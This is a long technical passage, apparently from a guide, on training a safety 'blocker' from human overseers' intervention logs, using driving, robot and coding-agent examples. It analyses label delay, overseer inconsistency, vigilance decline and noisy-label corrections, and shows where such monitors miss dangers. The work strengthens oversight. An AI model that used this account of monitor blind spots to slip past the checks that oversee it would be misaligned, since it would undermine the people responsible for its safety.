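6. **Look at the actions inside the window.** If the system was already braking hard when the overseer took over, the window would mark that braking as unsafe. These entries should keep their original label or drop out.

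7. **Train blockers with several lengths.** For the braking example, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds would be a sensible range. Engineers should compare the blockers on staged hazards with a known onset and on uneventful driving. Labels made with one of the windows would favour the blocker trained with the same window. The best choice is the shortest window with which the blocker acts before the point of no return and leaves a margin for the hazards it recognises late.

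8. **Measure the delay again as the system improves.** Overseers who trust the system more may wait longer, and a window that was long enough in the first month may be too short in the sixth.

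## Measuring and reducing inconsistency between overseers and over time

A look-back window corrects for a typical delay but not for inconsistent labels. Labels can be inconsistent because one person reacts differently to the same scene on different occasions, because people have different intervention thresholds, or because a person's threshold drifts over hours or months.

A blocker's score does not distinguish between disagreement among overseers, wavering by one overseer, and a gradual change in one overseer's threshold. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 10, and the log contains many scenes with a danger of 5. If one overseer has a threshold of 4, another has a threshold of 6, and they work equal hours, half of these scenes are labeled "intervened" and the blocker scores them 0.5. It gives the same score if a single overseer's threshold wavers around 5 or rises steadily from 4 to 6 during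 the year. These cases need different remedies. Collecting more labels helps locate a wavering overseer's average threshold, but it does not determine which of two disagreeing overseers the blocker should follow.

### One person watching the same video

The most direct way to measure how much one person's intervention labels vary is to show that person the same recording several times. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot controlled by π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose robot model, failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene.

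For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The second operator varied more, with 39% of marks differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

A difference of a third of a second can determine whether a label is useful. In the example of the car approaching a hidden obstacle, an intervention after 0.9 seconds is useful, but one a third of a second later comes too late.

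The operators were watching recordings, and after the first viewing they knew what would go wrong. That should have made their marks more alike, so live interventions may vary even more. But a robot arm often fails slowly, and people's timing varies more when they have more time, so timing may vary less for urgent hazards. Two operators are also too few to show how much people differ in general. Still, Mole and colleagues' study of steering failures also found that most of the variation in timing was within the same person.

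### What inconsistency does to a learner

Spencer and colleagues used a simulated overseer to test the effect of the intervention threshold, because they could set it exactly. The overseer took over when its score for the car's chosen action rose above the threshold, and handed back control when the score fell below it. They compared five thresholds after 200 steps of driving.

The car learned best when the overseer had an intermediate threshold for intervening. A very cautious overseer kept the car away from varied states it could have learned from, and had to do more of the driving. A very relaxed overseer hardly ever intervened, so the car received few corrections or demonstrations.

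This was a test of a policy, but something similar should hold for a blocker. A cautious overseer's log contains few states close to danger, so the blocker has to extrapolate where the danger begins. Relaxed overseers produce few unsafe labels, and many of those come late.

Spencer and colleagues used a car-racing video game to test inconsistency. The overseer was a neural network, which they regard as a stand-in for a novice human. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it treated some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. The learner improved quickly at first but then stopped improving, and its final policy depended heavily on its random starting values.

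The test shows that a poor overseer limits what a learner can achieve. It is weaker evidence about inconsistency, because the network was also an imperfect driver and the team did not run the same game with a consistent overseer for comparison.

### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch for brief, infrequent signals and found that they detected fewer after the first half hour (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Later work puts much of the decline earlier. *Underload on the Road*, which covers partly automated driving, reports that performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off for the next 30 to 90. One study cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* found a 15% drop in detection within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. Responses also slow down during a watch, so label delay grows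 along with the number of missed dangers.

To correct for this decline, it helps to know what causes it. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell danger from safety (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before reporting danger (the criterion, which corresponds to the intervention threshold):

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

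*H* is the share of dangerous scenes that the overseer flags, and *F* is the share of safe scenes they flag. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table shows two ways an overseer could get worse during a shift.

| | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
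| Later, with a higher threshold | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with poorer perception | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The overseer misses 31% of the dangers in both later cases, so a team can tell the cases apart only by the share of needless flags.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people's criterion for reporting or their sensitivity changes during a watch. Klein and Feltmate describe early experiments that found a higher criterion and others that found lower sensitivity. They also discuss a third explanation, that people stop attending for a while, which reduces both correct and false reports. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that growing reluctance to report explains much of the decline, but Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, treat the cause as unresolved.

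The meaning of a "did not intervene" label depends on whether the overseer has become reluctant to intervene or was daydreaming. A reluctant overseer's label still shows that nothing flagrantly dangerous happened, but a daydreaming overseer's label gives no information about safety. Eye tracking catches only some lapses in attention, because people can look at the road while thinking about something else.

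Applying these findings to safety drivers requires some guesswork. In typical experiments, signals appeared about 30 times an hour, whereas a safety driver may wait all day for a serious hazard. Traffic is also more varied than a laboratory display. Attention probably declines on the road too, but the 15-minute figure may not apply there.

### When dangers become rare

As a system improves, its overseers see fewer dangers. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, examined how the rarity of hazards affects drivers' judgements. They reanalysed five experiments in which drivers watched third-of-a-second clips from dashboard cameras and said whether the scene required an immediate response to avoid a collision. In four of the experiments, half of the clips contained a hazard in one session and 4% did in another.

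Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare, even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips. Another 48 drivers had rated the danger of every clip from 0 to 1. When drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, a scene had to be rated 0.30 higher in the low-hazard session before drivers called it a hazard half the time. Without feedback, it had to be rated 0.13 higher. Explaining the effect to drivers beforehand did not reduce it in the fifth experiment, which compared hazard rates of 10% and 1%.

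People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rarer. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people took 1.67 seconds on average to respond to a hazard when only half the trials contained one, but 0.28 seconds when all of them did. The figures come from separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

Other experiments found that people flag more borderline cases when bad cases become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell in steps from 50% to 6% for some participants. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In further studies, people saw more neutral faces as threatening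 when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

The effect remained even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become less common, when they instructed them to stay consistent, and when they offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common, the judgements shifted the other way.

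Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or signs of disease in medical images. People were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The increase in reluctance was larger when people received feedback after every trial. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, which suggests that the average is too high.

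A person who keeps answering "no" and is told each time that this was correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person may start to wonder whether they are missing something and say "yes" more readily. This shift is most likely when the category is vague, as with shades of blue.

Experience reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked medical professionals and novices to identify abnormal blood cells. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. There was little or no shift without feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices became more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts became less willing.

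None of these people were supervising a machine, so applying the findings to overseers is an inference. Overseers who let the system continue usually get feedback within seconds, when they see that nothing happened, but they seldom learn whether an intervention was necessary. For collisions, this should make them more reluctant to intervene as the system improves. For vaguer criteria, such as "drives uncomfortably", the shift that Levari and colleagues found seems more likely, and overseers would start to object to behaviour they once accepted. A log that covers two years of improvement could contain both shifts.

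### Trust and experience

Trust in the system also changes an overseer's threshold for intervening. Intervening later as trust grows may be reasonable if the system has proved reliable, but a log doesn't record whether trust or inattention caused the delay.

Few published measurements seem to exist of how professional safety drivers change over months. More data are available on people who supervise coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Users can approve each action beforehand, let the agent approve its own actions, or interrupt it while it works. Anthropic studied users of its agent Claude Code, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints the results. New users, with about 10 sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

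According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share grew with experience. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

This change affects what the labels mean, because an automatic approval reflects no judgement about the specific command, whereas a new user's approval may. Even manual approvals can be careless. In a survey of 203 coding agent users described in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code said they still often approved some kind of action without looking closely. A blocker trained on such approvals would learn to treat unread commands as safe.

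The interruptions are as hard to interpret as robot operators' takeovers. In SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users responded to 50.2% of the analysed turns with a correction, rejection, failure report or interruption. Many of these responses must concern code that doesn't work rather than danger.

Teams can also easily blame drift on the wrong cause. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 software developers before and after coding agents arrived in their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agents, so the change is not good evidence that agents made developers complacent. A team that suspects its overseers of trusting a new version too much should check whether the overseers of the old version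 have changed too.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two overseers watch the same 1,000 clips, each flags 50 as requiring an intervention, and 30 of those clips are the same. Each has 20 flags that the other lacks, so they disagree on 40 clips and agree on 96%. That sounds excellent, but most clips are uneventful. Two people who each flagged 50 clips at random would agree on

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%

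of them. Cohen's kappa is therefore

*κ* = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58.

The next table compares this result with three other cases, each with 1,000 clips.

| Flags by A | Flags by B | Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 500 | 500 | 480 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 30 | 100 | 30 | 93% | 0.44 |

Two overseers who never flag the same clip can still agree 90% of the time, so raw agreement is a poor measure of consistency when danger is rare. Kappa can also mislead. In the last row, B flags every clip that A flags and another 70. They may rank the clips identically and differ only in caution, yet their kappa is lower than in the first row. In the first row, both flag the same number of clips but disagree about which ones, and a difference in threshold can't explain that. Teams should therefore report the four counts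 (both flag, only A, only B, neither) along with kappa.

The team can show each overseer the same clips again a few weeks later to measure how much of the disagreement comes from overseers changing their own judgments. If A's second set of 50 flags also shares only 30 clips with the first, A's two sets differ as much as A's and B's do, and there is no sign that the two overseers have different standards.

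A similar comparison works for timing, using half the mean squared difference between the times of two marks on the same clip. For one team, this might be 0.09 seconds squared for the same person in the same week, 0.13 for two people in the same week, and 0.10 for the same person six months apart. Wavering then has a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. Differences between people have a variance of 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and drift has a variance of 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Relying on a single overseer would remove less than a third of this team's variance. The repeated clips should be scattered among many new ones, because people who recognise a clip may repeat their earlier answer.

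### Estimating each overseer's error rates

A majority vote is the usual way to combine several people's labels for the same clip, but it gives a careless overseer as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each person's reliability even when the right answers are unknown.

The method assumes that every clip is either dangerous or safe. Overseer *k* flags a dangerous clip with probability *h*<sub>k</sub> and a safe one with probability *f*<sub>k</sub>. The computer starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer and then repeats two steps:

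1. Estimate *h*<sub>k</sub> and *f*<sub>k</sub> for each overseer by comparing their labels with the current answers.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each clip is dangerous.

It stops when the numbers hardly change. Suppose it ends with 5% of clips being dangerous and these rates for three overseers:

| Overseer | Flags a dangerous clip | Flags a safe clip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% |
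| B | 60% | 1% |
| C | 80% | 10% |

If A alone flags a clip, the weight for "dangerous" is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0036, and the weight for "safe" is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.0169. The probability of danger is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0169), or 18%. If C alone flags it, the probability is only 2%, because C flags many safe clips. A majority vote would label both clips safe. If A and B flag a clip and C doesn't, the probability is 97%. A blocker can train on these probabilities as fractional labels.

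At least three people have to label the clips. With two overseers, the model has five unknowns (the share of dangerous clips and two rates for each person), but the table of their labels has only four counts, and only three of those are free to vary once the total is known. With three overseers, there are seven free counts and seven unknowns. Live interventions usually come from a single overseer, so the other labels have to come from people watching replays.

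It also assumes the overseers make their mistakes independently. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the camera, all three will miss the cyclist, and the model will give the clip a very high probability of being safe. Adding clips with a known answer, such as staged hazards, helps catch these shared mistakes. The estimates are also rough when dangerous clips are rare. With 50 dangerous clips, the estimate for a true flagging rate of 80% could easily fall anywhere between 69% and 91%.

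### A model of when a person steps in

Dawid and Skene's method estimates how often people err but not why they intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision itself. They assume that a person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and intervenes if their own action seems sufficiently better:

P(intervene) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>human</sub>) − expected *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>robot</sub>) − *c*).

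Here *Q* is the value of an action in state *s*, and *c* is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the result is zero and approaches 1 when the result is large and positive. This is a probit model. The full version averages over the actions the person might take.

An account by the University of Southern California, where both researchers work, gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people would step in if the glass were full of water, but they would be less likely to if it were empty, because a mistake would matter less.

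The formula covers each source of inconsistency. Φ represents wavering, where a person intervenes only some of the time in the same situation. People can also differ in *c*, and their expectations of the robot can change as they gain trust. Suppose the person's own action has a value of 5, they expect 3.5 from the robot, and *c* is 1. They intervene with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. If growing trust raises the expected value to 4.5, the probability falls to 31%. It also falls to 31% if trust stays the same and *c* rises to 2, perhaps because the overseer is tired. We therefore can't tell from the frequency of interventions whether trust or tiredness caused the drop.

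Ten people tested the model by supervising a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. They intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions, and better than always guessing "no intervention".

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limitations of their model. It uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, which is doubtful for a new overseer or a new software version. The researchers also set *c* themselves instead of estimating it for each person.

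A team building a blocker could go further and give each overseer a personal threshold *c*<sub>k</sub> while sharing one estimate of danger, *g*(*s*, *a*), across all of them:

P(overseer *k* intervenes) = Φ(*g*(*s*, *a*) − *c*<sub>k</sub>).

After training, the team chooses one value of *c* for the blocker, rather than using a mixture that depends on who worked the most hours. This only works if overseers see similar situations. If one person always drives at night and another by day, the model can't separate the driver's caution from the danger of the time of day, so the team should rotate drivers between shifts. The team can also correct the training for known error rates.

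### Reducing the inconsistency

Written criteria are the easiest remedy. Spencer and colleagues trained the overseer of their small car to step in at about the same time to collision or degree of instability wherever the car was. A rule such as "take over when the time to collision falls below 3 seconds" leaves less room for drift than "take over when it looks unsafe". The experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest that asking people to be consistent won't be enough. Regularly showing overseers a fixed set of example clips, some just above the threshold and some just below, should help more, so that they compare new scenes with these examples instead of last week's driving.

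The same set of clips can reveal drift. If an overseer flags 45 of 50 dangerous clips in January and 35 in June, the drop is too large to attribute to chance. The set should also include safe clips, to show whether the overseer has become more reluctant to flag clips or less able to spot danger.

Breaks work better than encouragement. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Two people in a test car could swap roles every 20 or 30 minutes. That interval is a guess based on laboratory tasks, and a team should check it by comparing responses to staged hazards at different points in the shift.

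Staged hazards can also counteract the effect of rarity. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people searched for rare targets without feedback, with short breaks in which targets were frequent and feedback was immediate. People became readier to report a target and stayed that way after the targets became rare again. An overseer might therefore spend ten minutes before each shift in a simulator, which has to present many hazards. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, novices who had become reluctant during a session with feedback and few abnormal cells stayed reluctant in the next session, even though half of its cells were abnormal at first.

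This training mainly changes the threshold, so it will also produce more needless interventions. The team needs to measure both. It should also mark staged hazards in the log, because they make danger look more common than it is.

In double review, two people label each clip independently and a third decides when they disagree. For 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, the first two reviews take about 11 hours in total. The team can therefore check every intervention, but only a random sample of the much larger number of uneventful hours. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, three blood specialists classified 748 cell images and all agreed on only 547 of them, or 73%. The team should store every reviewer's label as well as the final decision, because the methods above require the individual labels.

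### When disagreement is legitimate

Overseers may disagree because some are more cautious than others, without either side being wrong. One safety driver takes over when the car passes a cyclist with a metre to spare, while another accepts it. A driver who grew up cycling in that city may also know something the others don't. The methods above treat such disagreement as something to remove. If most drivers are more relaxed, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method would count the cautious driver's interventions as errors.

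The objection is good where no clear standard exists. Lyu and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks with a fairly clear answer, such as finding a gun in a bag, from those where people can reasonably differ, such as deciding whether a research proposal is ethical. Deciding how much room to give a cyclist lies somewhere in between. If a team averages its overseers' thresholds, it gets a level of caution that nobody chose and that changes with the staff rota. It is better to keep the individual labels, estimate each person's threshold, and have someone accountable for the system choose the blocker's threshold openly.

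Differences in caution don't justify every inconsistency. An operator who marks the same video at moments more than three seconds apart isn't expressing two defensible views of risk. Physical constraints also limit how late an overseer can reasonably intervene. People may disagree about whether to brake 60 or 45 metres before an obstacle, but if the car needs 33 metres to stop, an intervention at 30 metres is too late.

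## Training the blocker on labels known to contain errors

Some labels will still be wrong after a team has sorted its interventions by reason, corrected them for delay and compared its overseers. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose overseers fail to mark a share *a* of the dangerous actions and wrongly mark a share *b* of the safe ones, where "marked" means that the intervention label is "intervened". Let *η* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state is dangerous. The share of such actions that overseers mark is

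*p* = (1 − *a*)*η* + *b*(1 − *η*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*η* + *b*.

Training with the cross-entropy loss pulls the blocker's score towards this share, so with enough data the blocker learns to output *p*.

If a log contains 100,000 actions, 500 of them dangerous, and the overseers miss 20% of the dangerous actions (*a* = 20%) and wrongly mark 1% of the safe ones (*b* = 1%), they will mark 400 dangerous actions and 995 safe ones. Only 28.7% of the 1,395 marked actions are then dangerous.

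An action with a true 0.5 probability of being dangerous receives a score of 0.79 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.405. To block actions that are more likely dangerous than safe, a team must therefore lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.405.

Most teams will want to block at a much lower probability of danger. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the blocker should stop every action with a true probability of danger above 1%. The formula turns 1% into a score of 0.018, so the threshold has to rise from 0.01 to 0.018. If the team left it at 0.01, the blocker would stop every action with any risk, because even a safe action has a score of 0.01. The threshold moves down if it starts above *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 4.8% in this example, and up if it starts below.

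Wrong labels also distort the blocker's test results. A perfect blocker would stop exactly the 500 dangerous actions, but it would catch only 400 of the 1,395 actions the overseers labeled dangerous, so the team might well reject it.

### Correcting the loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Write *L*<sub>danger</sub> = −log *p* for the loss when the right answer is "dangerous" and *L*<sub>safe</sub> = −log(1 − *p*) for the loss when it is "safe". The corrected losses are

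marked action: [(1 − *b*) *L*<sub>danger</sub> − *a* *L*<sub>safe</sub>] / (1 − *a* − *b*),

unmarked action: [(1 − *a*) *L*<sub>safe</sub> − *b* *L*<sub>danger</sub>] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose an action is certainly dangerous and the blocker gives it a score of 0.9. With the right label, the ordinary loss is 0.105. With the error rates above, the corrected loss is −0.451 if the overseer marked the action and 2.330 if not. Overseers mark 80% of dangerous actions, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.451) + 0.2 × 2.330 = 0.105, the same as the loss with the right label. A blocker trained on the corrected loss estimates *η* directly, and its threshold needs no adjustment.

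Because the corrected loss of a marked action falls without limit as its score approaches 1, a large network can keep reducing the loss by memorising the marks. *Forward correction* avoids this by converting the network's estimate *p* into the expected share of marks, (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*, and comparing that with the label using the ordinary loss. Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, tried versions of both corrections and found that the forward one worked substantially better.

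Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, which weights errors on unmarked actions by (1 − *a* + *b*)/2 and errors on marked actions by one minus that weight. With the rates above, the weights are 0.405 and 0.595. Weighting errors this way has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.405.

The methods were tested by flipping labels at random. On an artificial data set, a standard classifier reached 90.8% accuracy with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of them wrong. On a heart disease data set of just 270 cases, the corrected loss gave 83% accuracy with 20% of labels wrong but only 57% with 40% wrong, hardly better than always guessing the more common class. The corrected loss is right on average but can be far off on a small data set, and blockers often have few examples of danger to train on.

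The team also has to know *a* and *b*. In the 2013 tests, accuracy usually changed little when the researchers supplied wrong rates, but those tests counted both kinds of mistake equally. A blocker with a low threshold is more sensitive to wrong rates. If the true *b* is 1% and the team assumes 2%, a threshold meant to stop actions with at least a 1% chance of being dangerous will stop only those with at least a 2.3% chance.

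### Why interventions break the assumption

These corrections assume that every dangerous action has the same chance of going unmarked, and every safe action the same chance of being marked needlessly. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls such errors class-dependent and contrasts them with instance-dependent errors, whose rate varies with the input. For example, doctors are more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a clear one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes instance-dependent errors as a better model of real labelling mistakes.

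Late interventions produce errors of the second kind. In the example of the car approaching a hidden obstacle, the blocker must act by the entry at 38 metres, but overseers mark only 32% of those entries. The rate of unmarked danger is therefore 68% there, and it is 95% at 50 metres. If *a* is 20% over the whole log, the correction lowers the threshold to 0.405. The scores at 38 and 36 metres are 0.32 and 0.37, so the blocker first acts at 34 metres. The car still hits the obstacle, at 6.3 metres per second instead of the 9.4 metres per second with a threshold of 0.5.

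An overseer's habits cause similar clusters of errors. Suppose one overseer works every night shift and never intervenes when the car passes close to a cyclist. Then *a* is 100% for close passes at night, and the blocker gives them the same score as an empty road.

Clustered errors also make a log look more informative than it is. In the braking example, a single reaction that comes 1.3 seconds late leaves thirteen entries wrongly labelled safe. A hundred wrong labels from eight approaches won't average out the way a hundred independent errors would.

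Nagaraj and colleagues relax part of the assumption. They argue that labels made around the same time are more likely to be wrong together, and they let the error rates change over time. While the classifier trains, a neural network learns how the rates change. This could suit an overseer whose attention declines during a shift. If *a* rises from 10% to 30% while *b* stays at 1%, the score for a true probability of 0.5 falls from 0.455 to 0.355, and the method could adjust for that. But it still assumes that, at any given time, errors depend only on the true class, so it can't correct for delay.

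### Which errors more data or another threshold can repair

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out when more data helps. For two classes, they measure how much the noisy labels reveal about the right answer in a given situation by

signal = (*p* − ½) / (*η* − ½),

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is again the share of marked examples. If an action is certainly dangerous and overseers mark it 80% of the time, the signal is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At 38 metres in the braking example, they mark it 32% of the time, so the signal is zero.

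More data reduces the error where the signal is positive, but halving the signal roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. Where the signal is zero, the labels favour the wrong answer, and no method that relies on them alone can guarantee a good result, however many labels there are.

The same theory implies that ignoring the errors is close to the best general strategy. The researchers tested this by training only a simple classifier on top of an image network that had learned from unlabelled pictures. It reached 95.7% accuracy on a set of photographs in which 40% of the human labels were wrong. They estimated that a wrong label was more likely than the correct one for at most 4% of the photographs. This design is sensible for a blocker too, since a simple classifier has little capacity to memorise individual errors. But when labels come late, a wrong label is more likely than the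 correct one in exactly the situations where a blocker has to act.

The theory counts all mistakes equally, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, studied other thresholds. Suppose that in each situation overseers get dangerous and safe actions wrong at the same rate *ρ*, but that *ρ* varies between situations. To block at a true probability *t*, the score threshold has to be

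*t* + *ρ*(1 − 2*t*).

For *t* = 0.5, the second term is zero and the threshold stays at 0.5 whatever the error rate. For *t* = 0.05, the threshold should be 0.05 where overseers make no errors, 0.14 where they get 10% wrong and 0.32 where they get 30% wrong. No single threshold is right for all three, so the team would have to know *ρ* in each situation to set the threshold correctly.

Menon and colleagues also found that, under some further conditions, the score still ranks actions correctly if overseers make the most errors in the most uncertain situations and fewer as the situations become clearer. Engineers can then find a good threshold by testing different values on a small set of clips with known answers. Late labels in the braking example also preserve the ranking, because the score rises as the car gets closer, so a threshold of 0.3 stops the car just in time. Takeovers at motorway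 exits disrupt the ranking because they can give a harmless exit a higher score than a stopped lorry.

| Error in the labels | Does more of the same data help? | Does another threshold help? |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips, evenly spread | Yes | Yes |
| Late interventions | No | Yes, if no safe situation scores as high |
| One overseer's habit | Only if others see the same situations | Sometimes |
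| Takeovers for reasons other than safety | No | Not if they outscore real dangers |
| A danger that nobody marks | No | No |

### Treating uneventful moments as unlabelled

When an overseer doesn't intervene, a team can treat the action as unlabelled instead of safe. Learning from positive and unlabelled data, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto studied in 2008, does this. In the formula, it corresponds to *b* = 0, so

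*η* = *p* / (1 − *a*).

If overseers mark 80% of dangers, a score of 0.24 from a blocker trained on their labels corresponds to a true probability of danger of 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. The team can estimate the 80% by staging hazards and counting how many the overseers mark.

This approach fits overseers who intervene only for good reasons but sometimes miss dangers. It is a poor fit for the unsorted log because it would treat all 1,395 marks as real dangers when 995 of them are not. If reviewers reduced *b* from 1% to 0.05%, about 50 wrong marks would remain beside 400 correct ones, and treating every mark as a real danger would be reasonable. The simple formula also works only if overseers miss all kinds of danger equally often. If they miss every close pass at night, those passes will score zero, and dividing by 0.8 won't change that.

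### Looking for suspect labels

*Confident learning*, published by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues in 2021, is a method for finding labels that disagree with a trained classifier's predictions. To apply it, a team divides the log into, say, five parts, trains a blocker on four and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this until every action has a score from a blocker that was not trained on its label. All entries from one drive should go into the same part, because neighbouring entries are nearly identical.

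The team then uses the average scores as thresholds. Suppose marked actions score 0.60 on average and unmarked ones 0.02. An unmarked action that scores 0.60 or more is probably a missed danger, and a marked action that scores 0.02 or less is probably a needless mark. The team can remove these examples or send them to a reviewer.

For a blocker, having a reviewer check suspected label errors is much better than removing them automatically. If a tree has fallen across the road only once in the log, a blocker that wasn't trained on that drive may give it a score near zero. Automatic removal would then delete the only example of this danger.

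Like the clean-up of the Road Runner labels, the method finds isolated mistakes but not habits such as lateness.

More elaborate methods share this weakness. In Co-Teaching, two networks train together, and each picks its lowest-loss examples for the other to train on, assuming their labels are correct. DivideMix splits the data by loss and discards the labels of the high-loss examples. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested both methods on errors with a known cause. They blurred or otherwise degraded photographs, had four image classifiers label them, and used one randomly chosen classifier's answer as the training label.

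When the labels came from photographs degraded with simulated snow, 19.4% of them were wrong. Training on the original photographs with these labels gave 78.9% accuracy with ordinary training, 84.3% with Co-Teaching and 67.6% with DivideMix. Labels from weaker classifiers that had seen undamaged photographs gave similar results at a similar error rate. At higher error rates the source of the errors mattered more. Co-Teaching and DivideMix could both fail on labels from degraded photographs, even though they worked with as many errors from weak classifiers. Strong degradation often caused many different objects to be given the same wrong label, such as "frog". Delay also causes one-sided errors in a blocker's labels, because it turns "dangerous" into "safe" and never the reverse. A good result on randomly flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on intervention labels.

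### Weighting missed dangers more heavily

A network that gives every action in the example log a low score agrees with 98.6% of the labels. To keep a network from learning to do this, a team can give marked actions more weight in the loss. Saunders and colleagues did this in Space Invaders and Road Runner, giving marked and unmarked examples equal total weight.

In the example log, equal weight means counting each marked action about 71 times. With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted blocker then stops any action whose true probability of danger is above 0.5%. Training without weights and choosing a very low threshold would in theory give the same result, but weighting can help a network learn from a handful of dangers. Weighting also counts each of the 995 needless marks about 71 times, so it works best after someone has removed them.

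*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extended the 2013 work to performance measures other than accuracy. It covers cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but it still assumes that label errors are random within each class.

### Leaving moments out or labelling them again

A team that knows which labels are doubtful can leave them out of training. This works well for errors caused by delay, because the doubtful labels lie just before an intervention. It works less well for errors caused by a person's habits, because removing every close pass at night, for example, would leave the blocker with no examples of that situation.

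The other option is to pay people to relabel selected clips. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* proposes a method for handling errors that depend on the input by having people relabel only a few examples. The benefit depends heavily on which clips are chosen. Reviewing all 1,395 marked actions at 20 seconds each takes less than eight hours and would remove most of the needless marks. Finding the 100 unmarked dangers is much harder because they are among 98,605 unmarked actions. Reviewing 1,000 of these at random would take more than five hours and uncover about one danger.

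Reviewers should therefore start with unmarked actions that have high scores and those just before each intervention. They should also review some situations that the team considers risky, such as close passes, regardless of score, because a blocker trained on the labels can't learn to flag dangers that every overseer ignored. A small random sample is also useful for estimating how often overseers miss something.

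### Modelling the overseer and the situation together

Dawid and Skene's method gives each overseer one pair of error rates for all clips. Item response theory, which researchers developed for analysing exams, also allows for clips of different difficulty. In its simplest form,

P(correct label) = *σ*(ability − difficulty),

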